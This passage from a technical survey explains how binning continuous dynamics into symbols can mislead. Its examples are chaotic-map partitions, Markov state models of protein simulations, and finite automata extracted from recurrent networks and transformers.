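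The team found similar curves for the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional chaotic map, and for measurements of the Belousov–Zhabotinskii reaction, an oscillating chemical reaction. A longer paper, *What symbolic dynamics do we get with a misplaced partition?* (2001), describes the loss of entropy as sometimes extreme and reports that many different trajectories can share one symbol sequence.

Markov order is just as sensitive to the threshold. Cafaro, Lord and colleagues (2015), in *Causation entropy from symbolic representations of dynamical systems*, estimated the order of the tent map's labels and got 3 with the cut at 0.444, 4 at 0.47, 0 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.516. Adding more cuts did not reliably lower the order. If the new cuts are the points that the map sends to the old ones, the order falls by one each time until it reaches one, but with cuts elsewhere it rose, fell or stayed the same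 without a visible pattern. Cafaro and colleagues conclude that Markov order depends on the observer's choice of cuts, even with unlimited data.

The probabilities of short words change smoothly as the threshold moves. At 0.516, where the estimated order is 5, H follows H with a probability of 0.467 instead of the 0.484 expected from independent labels, and a short recording would not show the difference. Topological entropy and Markov order are more sensitive. Topological entropy gives a word that occurs once in a million steps the same weight as a common one, and Markov order is a whole number that can jump when a tiny dependence appears. A small shift in the threshold therefore matters most for claims that a transition never happens or that memory lasts an exact number of steps.

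The threshold can also affect whether a sequence seems to have a direction in time. Arola-Fernández and Lacasa compared the word frequencies of the logistic map 4x(1 − x) read forwards and backwards. The continuous values clearly differ between the two directions, but the labels did not differ at all with a cut at 0.5 and differed most with a cut at 0.6. They also proved that in a long sequence of two labels, words of up to three labels have the same frequencies in both directions. A test of direction therefore needs words of at least four labels or at least three different labels.

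### Why good partitions are hard to find beyond one dimension

In one dimension, the generating cut is at the peak of the map. A chaotic map stretches and folds its space, and two points on opposite sides of the fold can land in the same place. Their futures are identical from then on, so only their labels before they land can distinguish them. The tent map folds only at its peak, 1/2.

In two dimensions the boundary has to be a curve, and a straight threshold on one measured variable will usually miss it. For the Hénon map, researchers conjecture that the boundary zigzags through points called primary homoclinic tangencies. At such a point, the curve along which nearby trajectories separate touches a curve along which they converge. There are infinitely many tangencies, and there is no general definition of which are primary. *Symbolic partition in chaotic maps* (Chai and Lan, 2021) recounts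 that different groups arrived at different partitions for one setting of the map, and that one pair of researchers concluded that the partition could be found only by trial and error.

Coupling also moves the boundary. *Entropy-based Generating Markov Partitions for Complex Systems* (2017) scanned 50 × 50 pairs of thresholds for two coupled logistic maps with different parameters. The pair that best approximated a generating partition had cuts near 0.72 and 0.86, whereas an isolated logistic map has its generating cut at 0.5.

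A researcher can look for a good partition by choosing the one with the highest entropy rate, the average amount of new information per label, because no partition can exceed the rate of the map. When Strelioff and Crutchfield tried 200 thresholds on 10,000 values of a slightly noisy logistic map, the estimated rate peaked at 1/2, the correct threshold. But *Estimating good discrete partitions from observed data* (Kennel and Buhl, 2002) shows that this approach fails when the partition is flexible. If a researcher divides the space into tiny boxes and gives each box a random label, the labels from a finite recording will look like coin tosses. They will have the highest possible entropy, but the researcher will learn nothing from them about the dynamics.

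Kennel and Buhl instead require that similar label sequences come from nearby points. Their method, symbolic false nearest neighbours, works as follows:

1. Place several centres in the space of measurements, each with a fixed label and an adjustable weight. Every data point takes the label of the centre with the largest value of weight divided by squared distance.
2. Turn the labels around each moment into a point in a square. With labels 0 and 1, the present and past labels form the binary digits of one coordinate, and the future labels form the digits of the other.
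3. For each moment, find its nearest neighbour in the square, which is the moment with the most similar labels before and after it.
4. Measure how far apart the two moments are in the original space, and express the distance as a rank from 0 to 1 among the distances between random pairs of data points.
5. Count the pairs whose rank exceeds a limit, usually between 0.01 and 0.3. These are the false neighbours.
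6. Adjust the centres and weights with a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines candidate solutions, and keep the partition with the fewest false neighbours.

In the tent map, the values 0.35 and 0.65 have the same future. A cut at 2/3 also gives them the same label. Their past labels can match too, and the method then counts them as false neighbours because they are 0.3 apart, farther than 51 per cent of random pairs. A cut at 1/2 gives them different labels.

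On 2,000 points from the Ikeda map, a two-dimensional chaotic system, the method found a partition close to one calculated from the equations. It also made far fewer large errors than equal-frequency bins on two experimental series, the intervals between bubbles and the heat released by a combustion engine. Kennel and Buhl caution that very different partitions can score almost equally well, partly because applying the map to a generating partition gives another generating partition. The method also assumes that the measurements describe the full state of the system. A low score shows that the labels locate the continuous state well, but it doesn't show that the state is discrete.

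*On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm* (2026) proves convergence results for the older geometric test that the method is named after. That test estimates how many successive measurements are needed to reconstruct a system's state. The theorems cover this use but not the choice of a partition.

### Noise and recent methods

Noise limits how precisely a longer word can locate the starting point. In the noiseless tent map, each new label halves the interval of possible starting points. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 enters at every step, further labels add little after about the seventh, when the interval is 1/128 wide. In *Knowing when to stop*, Cvitanović and Lippolis (2012) propose refining the partition only until noise makes neighbouring regions overlap. This limit varies from place to place because the map stretches and shrinks noise by different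 amounts. The result is a finite set of regions with a transition matrix. These regions are the smallest that can be distinguished despite the noise, so their number changes with the noise level.

Another option is to look for the partition of the underlying noise-free system. Kennel and Buhl did this with 5,000 points from the Lozi map, a relative of the Hénon map, after adding noise with 10 per cent of the signal's amplitude. Their result was close to the known noise-free partition.

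Work since 2020 has mostly pursued this second aim. Chai and Lan follow the curve along which trajectories separate and place the boundary at the points where it is about to fold. They checked one Hénon partition by comparing its entropy rate with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. The two should be equal for a correct partition of such a map, and both were about 0.263. The tent map cut at 2/3 would fail this check because its entropy rate is 0.462 and its exponent is 0.693.

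In *Machine-learning optimized measurements of chaotic dynamical systems via the information bottleneck*, Murphy and Bassett (2023) trained neural networks to assign each state one of two labels while keeping as much information as possible about the trajectory. With sequences of about ten labels, the partitions consistently captured at least 99 per cent of the information produced by the logistic, Hénon and Ikeda maps. The partition a network found depended on details of the training, such as which state in the sequence it had to predict.

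*The symbolic partition with generalized Koopman analysis* (Li, Guo and Lan, 2025) looks for patterns of weights that the map cancels in one step. On the tent map, suppose the values from 1/4 to 1/2 have a weight of +1 and those from 1/2 to 3/4 have a weight of −1. Both groups land on the upper half, where their weights add to zero, so there must be a fold between them, and the method then narrows down the region that contains it. *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (Li and Lan, 2026) extends the method to continuous-time systems by recording where the trajectory crosses a chosen surface. It notes that mathematicians have proved the existence of strict generating partitions, with one symbol sequence per trajectory, only for hyperbolic systems, where the stretching and contracting directions stay clearly separate.

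These tests used systems of one to three dimensions with known equations, whereas activation vectors have thousands of entries. The methods also work only if the system would be chaotic without noise. In the autoregressive process of the earlier example, x would simply decay to zero without noise, so there is no fold and no correct threshold to recover.

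## Protein simulations, where the error of binning is measured

Water molecules constantly jostle a protein, so chemists who simulate proteins cannot expect to find a generating partition. They accept that binning loses information and have worked out how much error a given set of bins causes.

Their tool is the Markov state model, which describes a molecule's motion as jumps between clusters of similar shapes. The raw data come from molecular dynamics, a method that calculates the forces on the atoms and moves them forward in tiny time steps. Sartore, Teichmann and Stock (2024), in *Markov-type state models to describe non-Markovian dynamics*, list five steps for building the model:

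1. Choose features of the molecule's shape, such as distances between its parts.
2. Reduce these features to a few variables.
3. Cluster the values into microstates, typically 100 to 1,000 of them.
4. Merge the microstates into macrostates, usually ten or fewer.
5. Estimate the transition matrix between the macrostates.

The matrix depends on a chosen lag time, τ. The researcher counts transitions from the cluster at one moment to the cluster τ later, ignoring visits to other clusters in between.

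The eigenvalues of the matrix describe the slow processes. One eigenvalue always equals 1 and belongs to equilibrium, where the share of molecules in each cluster no longer changes. Every other eigenvalue λ belongs to an imbalance that fades at its own rate, such as too many unfolded molecules and too few folded ones. The time it takes to fade by a factor of about 2.7 is the implied timescale:

t = −τ / ln λ

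Prinz, Wu and colleagues explain in *Markov models of molecular kinetics* (2011) that each simulation only has to run long enough to reach equilibrium within a cluster. Many short simulations can therefore together reveal processes much slower than any one of them could show.

The simulation is a Markov process because the present positions and velocities determine the probabilities of what follows. The sequence of labels is generally not Markov, for the same reason as in the autoregressive example.

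### When merged states keep the Markov property

Merging states loses nothing that matters for prediction if the chain is lumpable. The condition, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates from Kemeny and Snell, is that all members of a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. Kemeny and Snell's *Finite Markov Chains* (1976) uses the weather in the Land of Oz as an example:

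| | Next: rain | Next: nice | Next: snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now: rain** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Now: nice** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Now: snow** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Rain and snow can form one group, "bad weather", because a nice day follows either with probability 1/4. Rain and nice weather cannot form a "no snow" group, because snow follows rain with probability 1/4 but follows nice weather with probability 1/2.

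Suppose a researcher merges rainy and nice days into one label anyway. On the first snow-free day after snow, rain and nice weather are equally likely, so the chance of snow the next day is 0.375. If the second day is also snow-free, it is rainy with probability 0.8, since nice days never follow each other, and the chance of snow falls to 0.300. After a third such day it is 0.321. The chance of snow now depends on earlier days as well as the current label, because the number of days since the last snow affects how likely today is to be rainy rather than nice.

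*Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) studies when a merged chain has a finite Markov order above one. The merged chain here has no finite order, because each further day of history changes the probability slightly. According to *Geometric Aspects of Data-Processing of Markov Chains* (2022), merged labels generally follow a kind of hidden Markov model whose latent states are the original states.

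### A particle in a double well

In a landscape with two valleys, or wells, separated by a barrier, random kicks move a particle around in one well for a long time before a rare series of kicks carries it over the barrier. Each well is a metastable region. *Markov state models revisited* (Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman, 2026) describes such regions by how long the particle takes to spread out within one and how long it then takes to leave. The lag should be much longer than the first time and much shorter than the second.

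Sartore and colleagues use a simplified version with four positions in a row. Positions 1 and 2 form the left well, and positions 3 and 4 form the right well. At each step, the particle switches position within its well with probability k and crosses between positions 2 and 3 with probability h. With k = 0.2 and h = 0.01, it spreads out within a well in about 2 steps and leaves it after about 200 steps.

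A cut between 2 and 3 lies on the barrier. A particle that has just entered the right well goes back at the next step with probability 0.01, compared with about 0.005 for one that has been there long. The labels therefore have some memory, but it affects rare events and fades within a few steps.

A cut between 1 and 2 lies inside the left well. Position 1 now has label A, and the other three positions have label B. The label changes 20 times as often as the particle crosses the barrier, and most of these transitions are false because the particle never left its well. A particle that has just received label B is at position 2 and returns to A with probability 0.2. One that has kept label B for a long time is almost certainly in the right well and returns with a probability of about 0.005. As with the autoregressive signal, a researcher could mistake this drop in probability for growing commitment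 to a state.

The false transitions also make the slow process look fast. Its true timescale is 102 steps, and the two-label matrices give these values:

| Lag | Timescale, cut on the barrier | Timescale, cut inside the well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99.5 | 3.2 |
| 20 steps | 101.7 | 16 |
| 100 steps | 102.0 | 49 |

Even a cut on the barrier works badly if the particle spreads slowly within each well. For k = h = 0.1, the particle is no more likely to move within a well than to cross between wells. Sartore and colleagues found that simple counting then underestimates the timescale by almost a factor of two.

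Prinz and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a particle that moves continuously. They started it in the left well and used a lag of 250 steps. After one lag, 5 per cent of the probability was on the right. The Markov model predicted 9.5 per cent after two lags, but the true figure was 8.8 per cent. Many particles that had just crossed were still near the top of the barrier and fell back, but the model treats them as already settled in the right well.

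### How large the error is

Sarich, Noé and Schütte (2010), in *On the Approximation Quality of Markov State Models*, proved an upper limit on the difference between the model's predictions and the true probabilities after k lags:

error ≤ (mδ + η) · [√m · (k − 1) · δ + η · (1 − η^(k−1)) / (1 − η)] · λ^k

Here m is the number of slow processes the researcher wants to describe, and λ is the eigenvalue of the slowest one. The choice of bins affects δ, and the lag affects η.

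The profile of a slow process is the eigenfunction that gives the imbalance a value at every position. Binning replaces this profile with a staircase that has one level per bin, and δ measures how far the staircase is from the profile. In a double well, the profile is nearly flat and positive in one well, nearly flat and negative in the other, and steep at the barrier. A cut inside a well leaves the steep part within one bin, where a single level fits it badly. Several narrow bins near the barrier follow the slope closely.

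The other quantity, η, equals exp(−τΔ), where Δ is the difference in decay rate between the slowest process and the fast ones that the model ignores. A longer lag τ gives the fast processes more time to decay, so η shrinks. The model also treats the particle as settled in its bin less often over a given period, but it can't describe anything that happens within one lag.

Prinz and colleagues compared four partitions of a double well whose barrier is at 50:

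| Cuts | Error of the staircase | Lag needed for a timescale within 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.011 | about 2,000 steps |
| 40 | 0.047 | not reached before the process has relaxed |
| 10, 20, … 90 | 0.0023 | about 1,500 steps |
| 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 | 0.0017 | about 500 steps |

The most accurate partition has narrow bins around the barrier. The particle crosses these bins quickly, so they are not metastable states of the system. In a landscape with three wells, a partition into the three metastable regions needed a lag of about 1,000 steps to match the accuracy that 12 bins concentrated near the barriers reached with a lag of about 200. An accurate transition matrix is therefore not evidence that its bins are states.

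Sarich and colleagues found that dividing a double well into more bins of equal width sometimes increased the error, because the bin boundaries moved away from the barrier. Splitting existing bins where the profile was steepest always reduced the error. With real data, however, the true profiles are unknown, and each additional bin leaves fewer transitions to count per bin.

Prinz and colleagues also tested how much the partition matters for a real molecule, a short peptide. They placed the cluster centres by three methods and used between about 10 and 1,000 clusters. At long lags, the two slowest timescales were about 25 and 10 nanoseconds every time. This consistency is much better evidence about the molecule than a rule that holds under only one partition.

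The limit on the error shrinks to zero at long times for any partition, so even a bad model gives the correct long-run share of time in each bin. Matching the label frequencies is therefore not evidence that a model's transition rules are correct. The theory also assumes a process at equilibrium, whose statistics are the same forwards and backwards in time, so the limit does not automatically apply to a language model's reasoning.

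### The two standard checks

To make an implied-timescale plot, the researcher estimates the matrix at many lags and plots the timescales. If the labels form a Markov chain, the timescales do not depend on the lag. In practice, they usually rise and then level off, and the researcher chooses a lag on the level part. In the table, the timescales for the cut inside the well are still rising at 100 steps, which a researcher would take as a sign that something is wrong. *Exploring the free energy gain of phase separation via Markov State Modeling* (2017) points out that constant timescales are not a strict test, because the eigenvectors must stay constant too.

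The Chapman–Kolmogorov test, which researchers now also apply to language-model activations, checks predictions directly. It compares the matrix for one lag, raised to the power k, with the matrix measured over k lags:

T(τ)^k ≈ T(kτ)

In the four-position example with the cut on the barrier, the one-step matrix predicts that a particle from the left well will be on the left 20 steps later with probability 0.909, and the true value is 0.911. With the cut inside the well, the matrix predicts that a particle starting in A will be in A 20 steps later with probability 0.25, but the true value is 0.47.

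Prinz and colleagues ran the test on a million steps of their double well. Two bins with the cut on the barrier failed at a lag of 100 steps and did well at 500. Six bins with cuts near the barrier passed at 100. The test can't detect an error at k = 1, where the two sides are equal by construction, or at very long times, when both have reached equilibrium. A short recording also makes the test easier to pass, because the uncertainty is larger.

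### What a pass leaves open

The Chapman–Kolmogorov test checks whether a transition matrix predicts later labels, and processes without states can pass it. Independent random values pass with any cut, because the rows of their matrix are identical and multiplying the matrix by itself leaves it unchanged. The tent map cut at 2/3 also passes, because its labels form an exact first-order chain. The autoregressive signal fails at a lag of one step when cut at its median, but it passes when cut finely enough, because finer cuts can make the error as small as desired.

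A large gap between the timescales is better evidence of metastability. The slowest process in the four-position chain takes 102 steps and the next slowest takes 2, so the particle settles within a well long before it leaves. The autoregressive signal with a = 0.9 has timescales of 9.5 steps, 4.7 steps, 3.2 steps and so on, with no clear division between fast and slow.

Coarse bins can exaggerate such a gap. When the same signal is cut into thirds, the one-step matrix gives timescales of 4.4 and 1.2 steps. Their ratio is almost four, while the true ratio is two. Researchers should therefore compare timescales only after they have levelled off, and check the gap with finer bins.

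### Recent practice

Researchers still rely on both checks. *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* describes the Chapman–Kolmogorov test as the rigorous validation that visual inspection of a simulation does not provide. *Molecular simulations of enzymatic phosphorylation of disordered proteins and their condensates* uses the timescales to choose a lag and then applies the test. It also compares an energy difference calculated from the model with its expected value, and finds agreement at lags of 10 steps or more. This agreement is useful evidence because it does not come only from the transition probabilities between labels.

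Recent work has also examined the steps before clustering. When a researcher reduces a molecule's shape to a few variables, shapes on opposite sides of a barrier can end up with similar values. Small fluctuations then look like transitions. In *Lost in Projection?*, Sartore, Nagel and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in a 300-microsecond simulation of HP35, a small, fast-folding protein. The raw data gave about twice the correct number of folding events. Smoothing the distances within the molecule over 4 nanoseconds reduced the count to about 30, which implies a folding time of about 2 microseconds, in line with earlier work.

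Smoothing also raised the number of microstates from 32 in the raw data to 547 with a 4-nanosecond window and 990 with a 10-nanosecond window. In a simulated example with three known wells, smoothing recovered a well that had disappeared when the team reduced two variables to one. This supports the team's view that smoothing reveals real detail in the protein. But the number of microstates also depends on the preprocessing, so it is not a count of the protein's natural states.

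An older remedy, called coring, counts a transition only if the molecule stays in its new state for a minimum time. *Real-time observation of ligand-induced allosteric transitions in a PDZ domain* (2020) found that without coring, the probability of staying in a state dropped sharply at first instead of decaying exponentially, a sign of false crossings. Requiring a minimum stay of one nanosecond removed the drop. But *Selecting Features for Markov Modeling* (2023) notes that coring cannot separate two states that the chosen variables have merged. Coring also makes the labels more persistent, much like the two-quarter rule for recessions, so persistence after coring is weak evidence of metastability.

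Aristoff and colleagues question the use of a single transition matrix for everything. They note that even a chain of three amino acids has more than 100 energy basins, so the clusters in a protein model inevitably contain several. They illustrate the consequences with a particle on a row of eight positions with no energy basins. It moves left, moves right or stays put with equal probability, except at the ends, where it stays more often. If a researcher groups the positions into four pairs, the usual model gives an average travel time of 36 steps from the first pair to the last, when the true average is 60. The error arises because the model treats both positions in a pair as equally likely, while a particle travelling right tends to be in the left one.

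More data would not correct this error. Aristoff and colleagues instead estimate a second matrix from particles that start in the first region and return there whenever they reach the last. With unlimited, properly weighted data, this matrix gives the correct travel time for any clusters and any lag. It also gives the correct time for the eight positions, where the pairs are arbitrary divisions of a uniform row, so a correct travel time does not show that the clusters are states.

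## Finite automata extracted from recurrent neural networks

Chemists test the bins of a protein model by checking how well the current bin predicts later ones. Recurrent neural networks allow a stricter test because they also take inputs and produce outputs. A researcher can start the network from two activation vectors in the same bin, give it the same inputs, and check whether the outputs match.

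A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step it computes a new activation vector h from the previous vector and the current symbol x, and then an output y from the new vector:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)), y(t) = g(h(t))

A finite automaton works the same way, except that h is one of a fixed list of states. For example, an automaton with the states "even" and "odd" can track whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged. A formal language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton can recognize it.

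Around 1990, Cleeremans and colleagues, Giles and colleagues, and Watrous and Kuhn trained recurrent networks on formal languages and looked for automata inside them. They recorded the activation vectors, divided them into regions, and treated each region as a state. They found the transitions between states by feeding in each symbol and noting which region the network moved to. Some researchers divided each unit's range into equal intervals, while others used clustering. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained on short strings often correctly classified every test string, including strings up to 1,000 symbols long. It concludes that the networks emulate finite automata.

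### Nearby vectors with different futures

*Fool's Gold* (Kolen, 1993) objected that these methods ignore how automata theory defines a state. Two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Clustering instead merges vectors that are close together, even though close vectors can lead to different outputs for the same future inputs.

Kolen's example is a network with three units and no input. Its output is A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. Kolen started it from 1,000 points in a ball of radius 0.01, which any reasonable clustering would treat as one state. After one step the points were still together, but the ball had stretched in one direction. At step 7 the points first gave different outputs, some A and some B. By step 17 they were spreading along a sheet, and by step 50 they covered the whole attractor, the region in which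 the network's activity stays.

Smaller clusters only delay the split. Another of Kolen's examples is the map x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number and drops the whole part. Like the tent map, it doubles small distances, so clusters 1,000 times narrower stay together for only about ten more steps. Kolen divides its range into thirds labelled A, B and C. Half of A maps to A and half to B, B maps to C and A, and C maps to B and C. The resulting table looks like an automaton that moves between states at random, although the map is deterministic. Even a generating partition would not remove this apparent randomness, because a single label does not identify the path.

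The argument shows that extraction can fail, but not how often. Kolen set the weights of the three-unit network directly, and a network trained on a regular language need not be chaotic.

### A rotating point and two kinds of grammar

Kolen's second argument concerns the complexity of the grammar. A point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer regularly notes whether it is in the right half (r) or the left half (l). Suppose it moves 50 degrees between observations and starts 5 degrees inside the right half. The labels for the first five turns are:

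rrrrllll rrrllll rrrllll rrrrlll rrrrlll

The point then returns to its starting position, and the sequence repeats. Kolen calls a run of r's followed by a run of l's a "sentence". Each half takes 3.6 observations on average, so every run has three or four labels, and this point produces only three different sentences. A finite automaton can easily recognize them.

Slower points produce longer runs. Kolen pools the sentences of many points with different speeds, much as a linguist might describe a language from many speakers. The pooled language contains rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ for every n from 1 upwards. No finite automaton can recognize it, because the automaton would have to remember an unlimited number of r's to check the number of l's. A context-free grammar can generate it, since its rules can place a matching pair of symbols around a smaller sentence:

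S → rSl, S → rl, S → rll, S → rrl

Using the first rule twice and then the third gives rrrllll, one of the sentences above.

Now the observer divides the circle into three equal regions, r, c and l. The same point with the same start gives:

rrrcclll rrcclll rrcccll rrcccll rrrccll

In the pooled language, the lengths of all three runs must agree to within one. A machine for context-free languages keeps its count on a stack, and Wiles, Blair and Bodén explain in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that it cannot reuse information after removing it from the stack. It can match the c's to the r's, but then it has nothing left to compare with the l's. The language therefore needs a more powerful context-sensitive grammar. Kolen correctly concludes this, but his reason, that the language is a finite union of context-sensitive languages, is not enough, since such a union can be simpler than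 its parts.

The points move in the same way in both cases, so the rise in complexity comes from the extra boundary. But the result concerns the whole family of points. A single point at a fixed speed produces at most three sentences with two regions and at most seven with three, and a finite automaton can recognize either set. The argument is therefore a reason for caution about grammars inferred from many systems, or from one system running at many speeds, but it does not show that adding a region would change the class of a single network's grammar.

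### Clusters before any training

Clusters can also appear in a network that has learned nothing. Take a single unit that reads the symbols a and b:

after a: h → 0.3h, after b: h → 0.3h + 0.7

If h starts between 0 and 1, it is between 0 and 0.3 after an a, and between 0.7 and 1 after a b. Two symbols give four separate clusters:

| Last two symbols | Range of h |
|---|---|
| aa | 0 to 0.09 |
| ba | 0.21 to 0.30 |
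| ab | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| bb | 0.91 to 1 |

Clustering these values would produce four compact states with perfectly consistent transitions. The states arise because the map is contractive. Each step shrinks existing differences between values to 30 per cent of their size, so recent symbols determine most of the value.

Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, used this effect to reinterpret a well-known result from Cleeremans and colleagues. They had trained a network to predict the next symbol in strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial grammar from psychology experiments, and attributed the clusters in its activation vectors to training. Kolen built a two-unit network with random weights and fed it every Reber string of up to eight symbols. Its activation vectors clustered by the last two symbols. Since those symbols also determine the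 grammar's state, the clusters matched the grammar's states even though the network was untrained.

Cleeremans's group published a diagram of a network that, before training, already had clusters based on the most recent symbol. Kolen suggested that training mostly adjusts how the network reads its clusters, although training must also arrange the clusters so that a single output layer can use them.

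Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková later found, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, that the clusters in untrained networks with small weights correspond to the contexts of a Markov model, which are recent symbols that help predict the next one. They extracted working predictive models from these clusters. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén call the tendency an architectural bias because it comes from the network's design.

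Tiño and Hammer (2003), in *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that the clusters form fractals, with smaller clusters inside larger ones, and that the entropy of the input limits the fractals' dimension. In the one-unit example, the dimension is the topological entropy of the input divided by −ln 0.3, which is 0.58 if a and b can occur in any order and 0.40 if b never follows b. The geometry of the activations therefore reflects a rule in the input that the network has not learned.

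The clusters of an untrained network can be useful for prediction, but they are not evidence that training created states. To show that it did, a researcher has to compare the trained network with an untrained one. It also helps to choose a language such as parity, where the state can't be determined from the last few symbols.

### Refining the grid

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a test for whether a network behaves like a finite automaton. They first divided its activation vectors into two regions, one leading to "accept" and the other to "reject". They split any region whose points went to different regions after the same symbol, and repeated this step. If the splitting stops, all points in a region produce the same outputs for every future input, so the regions are states in Kolen's sense.

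A computer has to approximate the vectors by points on a grid, and on a finite grid the splitting always stops. Blair and Pollack therefore compared two grids. If the automaton is real, the number of states should settle as the grid becomes finer. They trained seven two-unit networks on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven regular languages over two symbols. All seven learned their training strings, but the results of the test varied:

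| Network | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid |
|---|---|---|
| First language | 2 | 2 |
| Second language | 341 | 881 |
| Fourth language, early in training | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| Fourth language, later | 4 | 4 |
| Fifth language | 21 | 7 |

Three of the seven networks still had no finite automaton after 10,000 passes through the training data. In the fourth network, one appeared between passes 371 and 372, when the weights changed by only 0.004 in total and the extracted automaton shrank from 2,564 states to 4. The fifth network's vectors looked like scattered points, yet the method found seven states. An automaton can therefore exist without visible clusters, and the untrained networks show that visible clusters are not enough evidence that a network has learned one.

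A network that no finite automaton can describe may be counting. Suppose a unit starts at 1, halves its value for each a and doubles it for each b. It returns to 1 when it has read as many b's as a's. Each difference between the two counts has its own value, so no finite set of bins can fully describe the unit's behavior. Wiles and colleagues describe trained networks that count in a similar way. They add that noise eventually makes the count unreliable, because the values become too close together to distinguish.

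Blair and Pollack did not claim that comparing two grids proves anything, and grids become impractical with many units. They also cite a result by Casey that supports the earlier extraction work by showing that if a network robustly implements an automaton, the method of Giles and colleagues will find it on a fine enough grid.

### Networks with stable states

Recurrent networks can store discrete states reliably. For example, a unit that follows h → tanh(3h) settles near +0.995 or −0.995, depending on where it starts. If noise pushes it 0.1 towards zero, the next step brings it back to within 0.005 of its resting value. Unlike the untrained example, this rule has two resting values, so the unit can store a choice between them indefinitely.

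In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles programmed random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states into networks by setting a small share of the weights. They also proved that networks built this way classify strings of any length correctly. They acknowledge that trained networks often get worse on long strings because their states are unstable, so the proof establishes that stable networks can exist, but not that training produces them.

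*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that the activations of trained networks were almost binary and formed very compact clusters. It proposes checking such clusters by feeding in strings several orders of magnitude longer than the training strings, and by disturbing the activations to see whether normal behaviour returns.

### Checking states by their behaviour

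Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, turned the behavioural definition of a state into an extraction method:

1. An algorithm called L\* asks the network to classify chosen strings and proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
2. A second automaton comes from a partition of the activation vectors, which starts as a single region.
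3. The program explores both automata together. Suppose two strings reach the same region but different states of the proposed automaton. The program finds an ending for which those two states give different answers, adds it to both strings, and runs the network on them.
4. If the network contradicts the proposed automaton, L\* revises it. Otherwise the region contains two vectors with different futures, and the program splits it.

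Every split is therefore justified by a concrete input. The method recovered the correct automaton for all seven Tomita languages in under two seconds each. On networks trained on random ten-state automata, it usually found 10 or 11 states. Cutting each unit's range in half often produced more than 60,000 states on the same networks, and the extraction was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds.

Weiss and colleagues also trained networks to recognize balanced parentheses. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited nesting, but the method found automata that were correct to a depth of eight. K-means with up to 100 clusters only came close to a depth of three. The queries exposed errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network had classified about 44,600 training strings perfectly but accepted a string with unbalanced parentheses, and another accepted "25.net" as an email address.

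Even when the two automata agree, the network may disagree with them on some strings. For networks with complicated behaviour, the automaton grows without becoming accurate. The automaton extracted from the email network had 134 states but did little better than chance on the network's training strings.

A correct automaton doesn't prove that the network learned anything either. If the untrained unit above accepts whenever h exceeds 0.5, a two-state automaton for "strings ending in b" describes it exactly.

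Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, extract an automaton using only a fixed set of strings. They start with a tree with a separate state for every prefix of those strings. They merge two states if the network accepts both or rejects both, and if the cosine similarity of their activation vectors (1 for the same direction) exceeds 0.99. A standard procedure then removes redundant states. With 300 strings, this method produced the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages every time. On the seventh, accuracy averaged 99.6 per cent, and three runs out of five were exactly right. K-means also succeeded on the first six but reached only 57 per cent on the seventh, so success on easy languages is weak evidence that a clustering method is reliable.

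On the second language, lowering the similarity threshold to 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. Besides similarity, state merging checks only whether the network accepts both strings as they stand, so it could still merge two vectors that lead to different results on later input. Merrill and Tsilivis justify using distance by pointing out that trained units tend to saturate near −1 or +1, which leaves a finite number of possible vectors. A chaotic network like Kolen's would not satisfy this assumption. Merrill and Tsilivis also found that training a network after it had reached perfect accuracy usually reduced the number of states before the final clean-up, which suggests that training itself merges states.

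### Recent work, including transformers

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed this merging during training. They trained a recurrent network on parity with every string of up to ten symbols, and extracted an automaton after each pass. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge until only a finite number remained, and the network then solved strings of up to 10,000 symbols. All 103,460 pairs of vectors that merged agreed on all future outputs.

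They attribute this to the output changing smoothly with the activation vector. If two strings need the same outputs and one already gets them, moving the other's vector closer to the first's reduces its error. This is some of the best evidence that training can create states, because the recency clusters of an untrained network cannot be used to solve parity.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are harder to treat as automata because they process all earlier symbols at once and carry no single vector forward. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) first approximate the transformer with a system that does carry such a vector, then extract an automaton from that system. They describe the resulting state transitions as a "simulation" of how the transformer works.

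Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the method of Weiss and colleagues directly to the vector just before the output. The method usually recovered the correct automaton when a small transformer had learned the language. It also returned the correct automaton for parity in two runs out of three, although the transformers made their first mistake after about 17 symbols on average and did no better than chance near the end of 100-symbol strings. The method missed these errors because it had checked only short strings. Even a behavioural test can therefore produce an automaton that the network does not implement.

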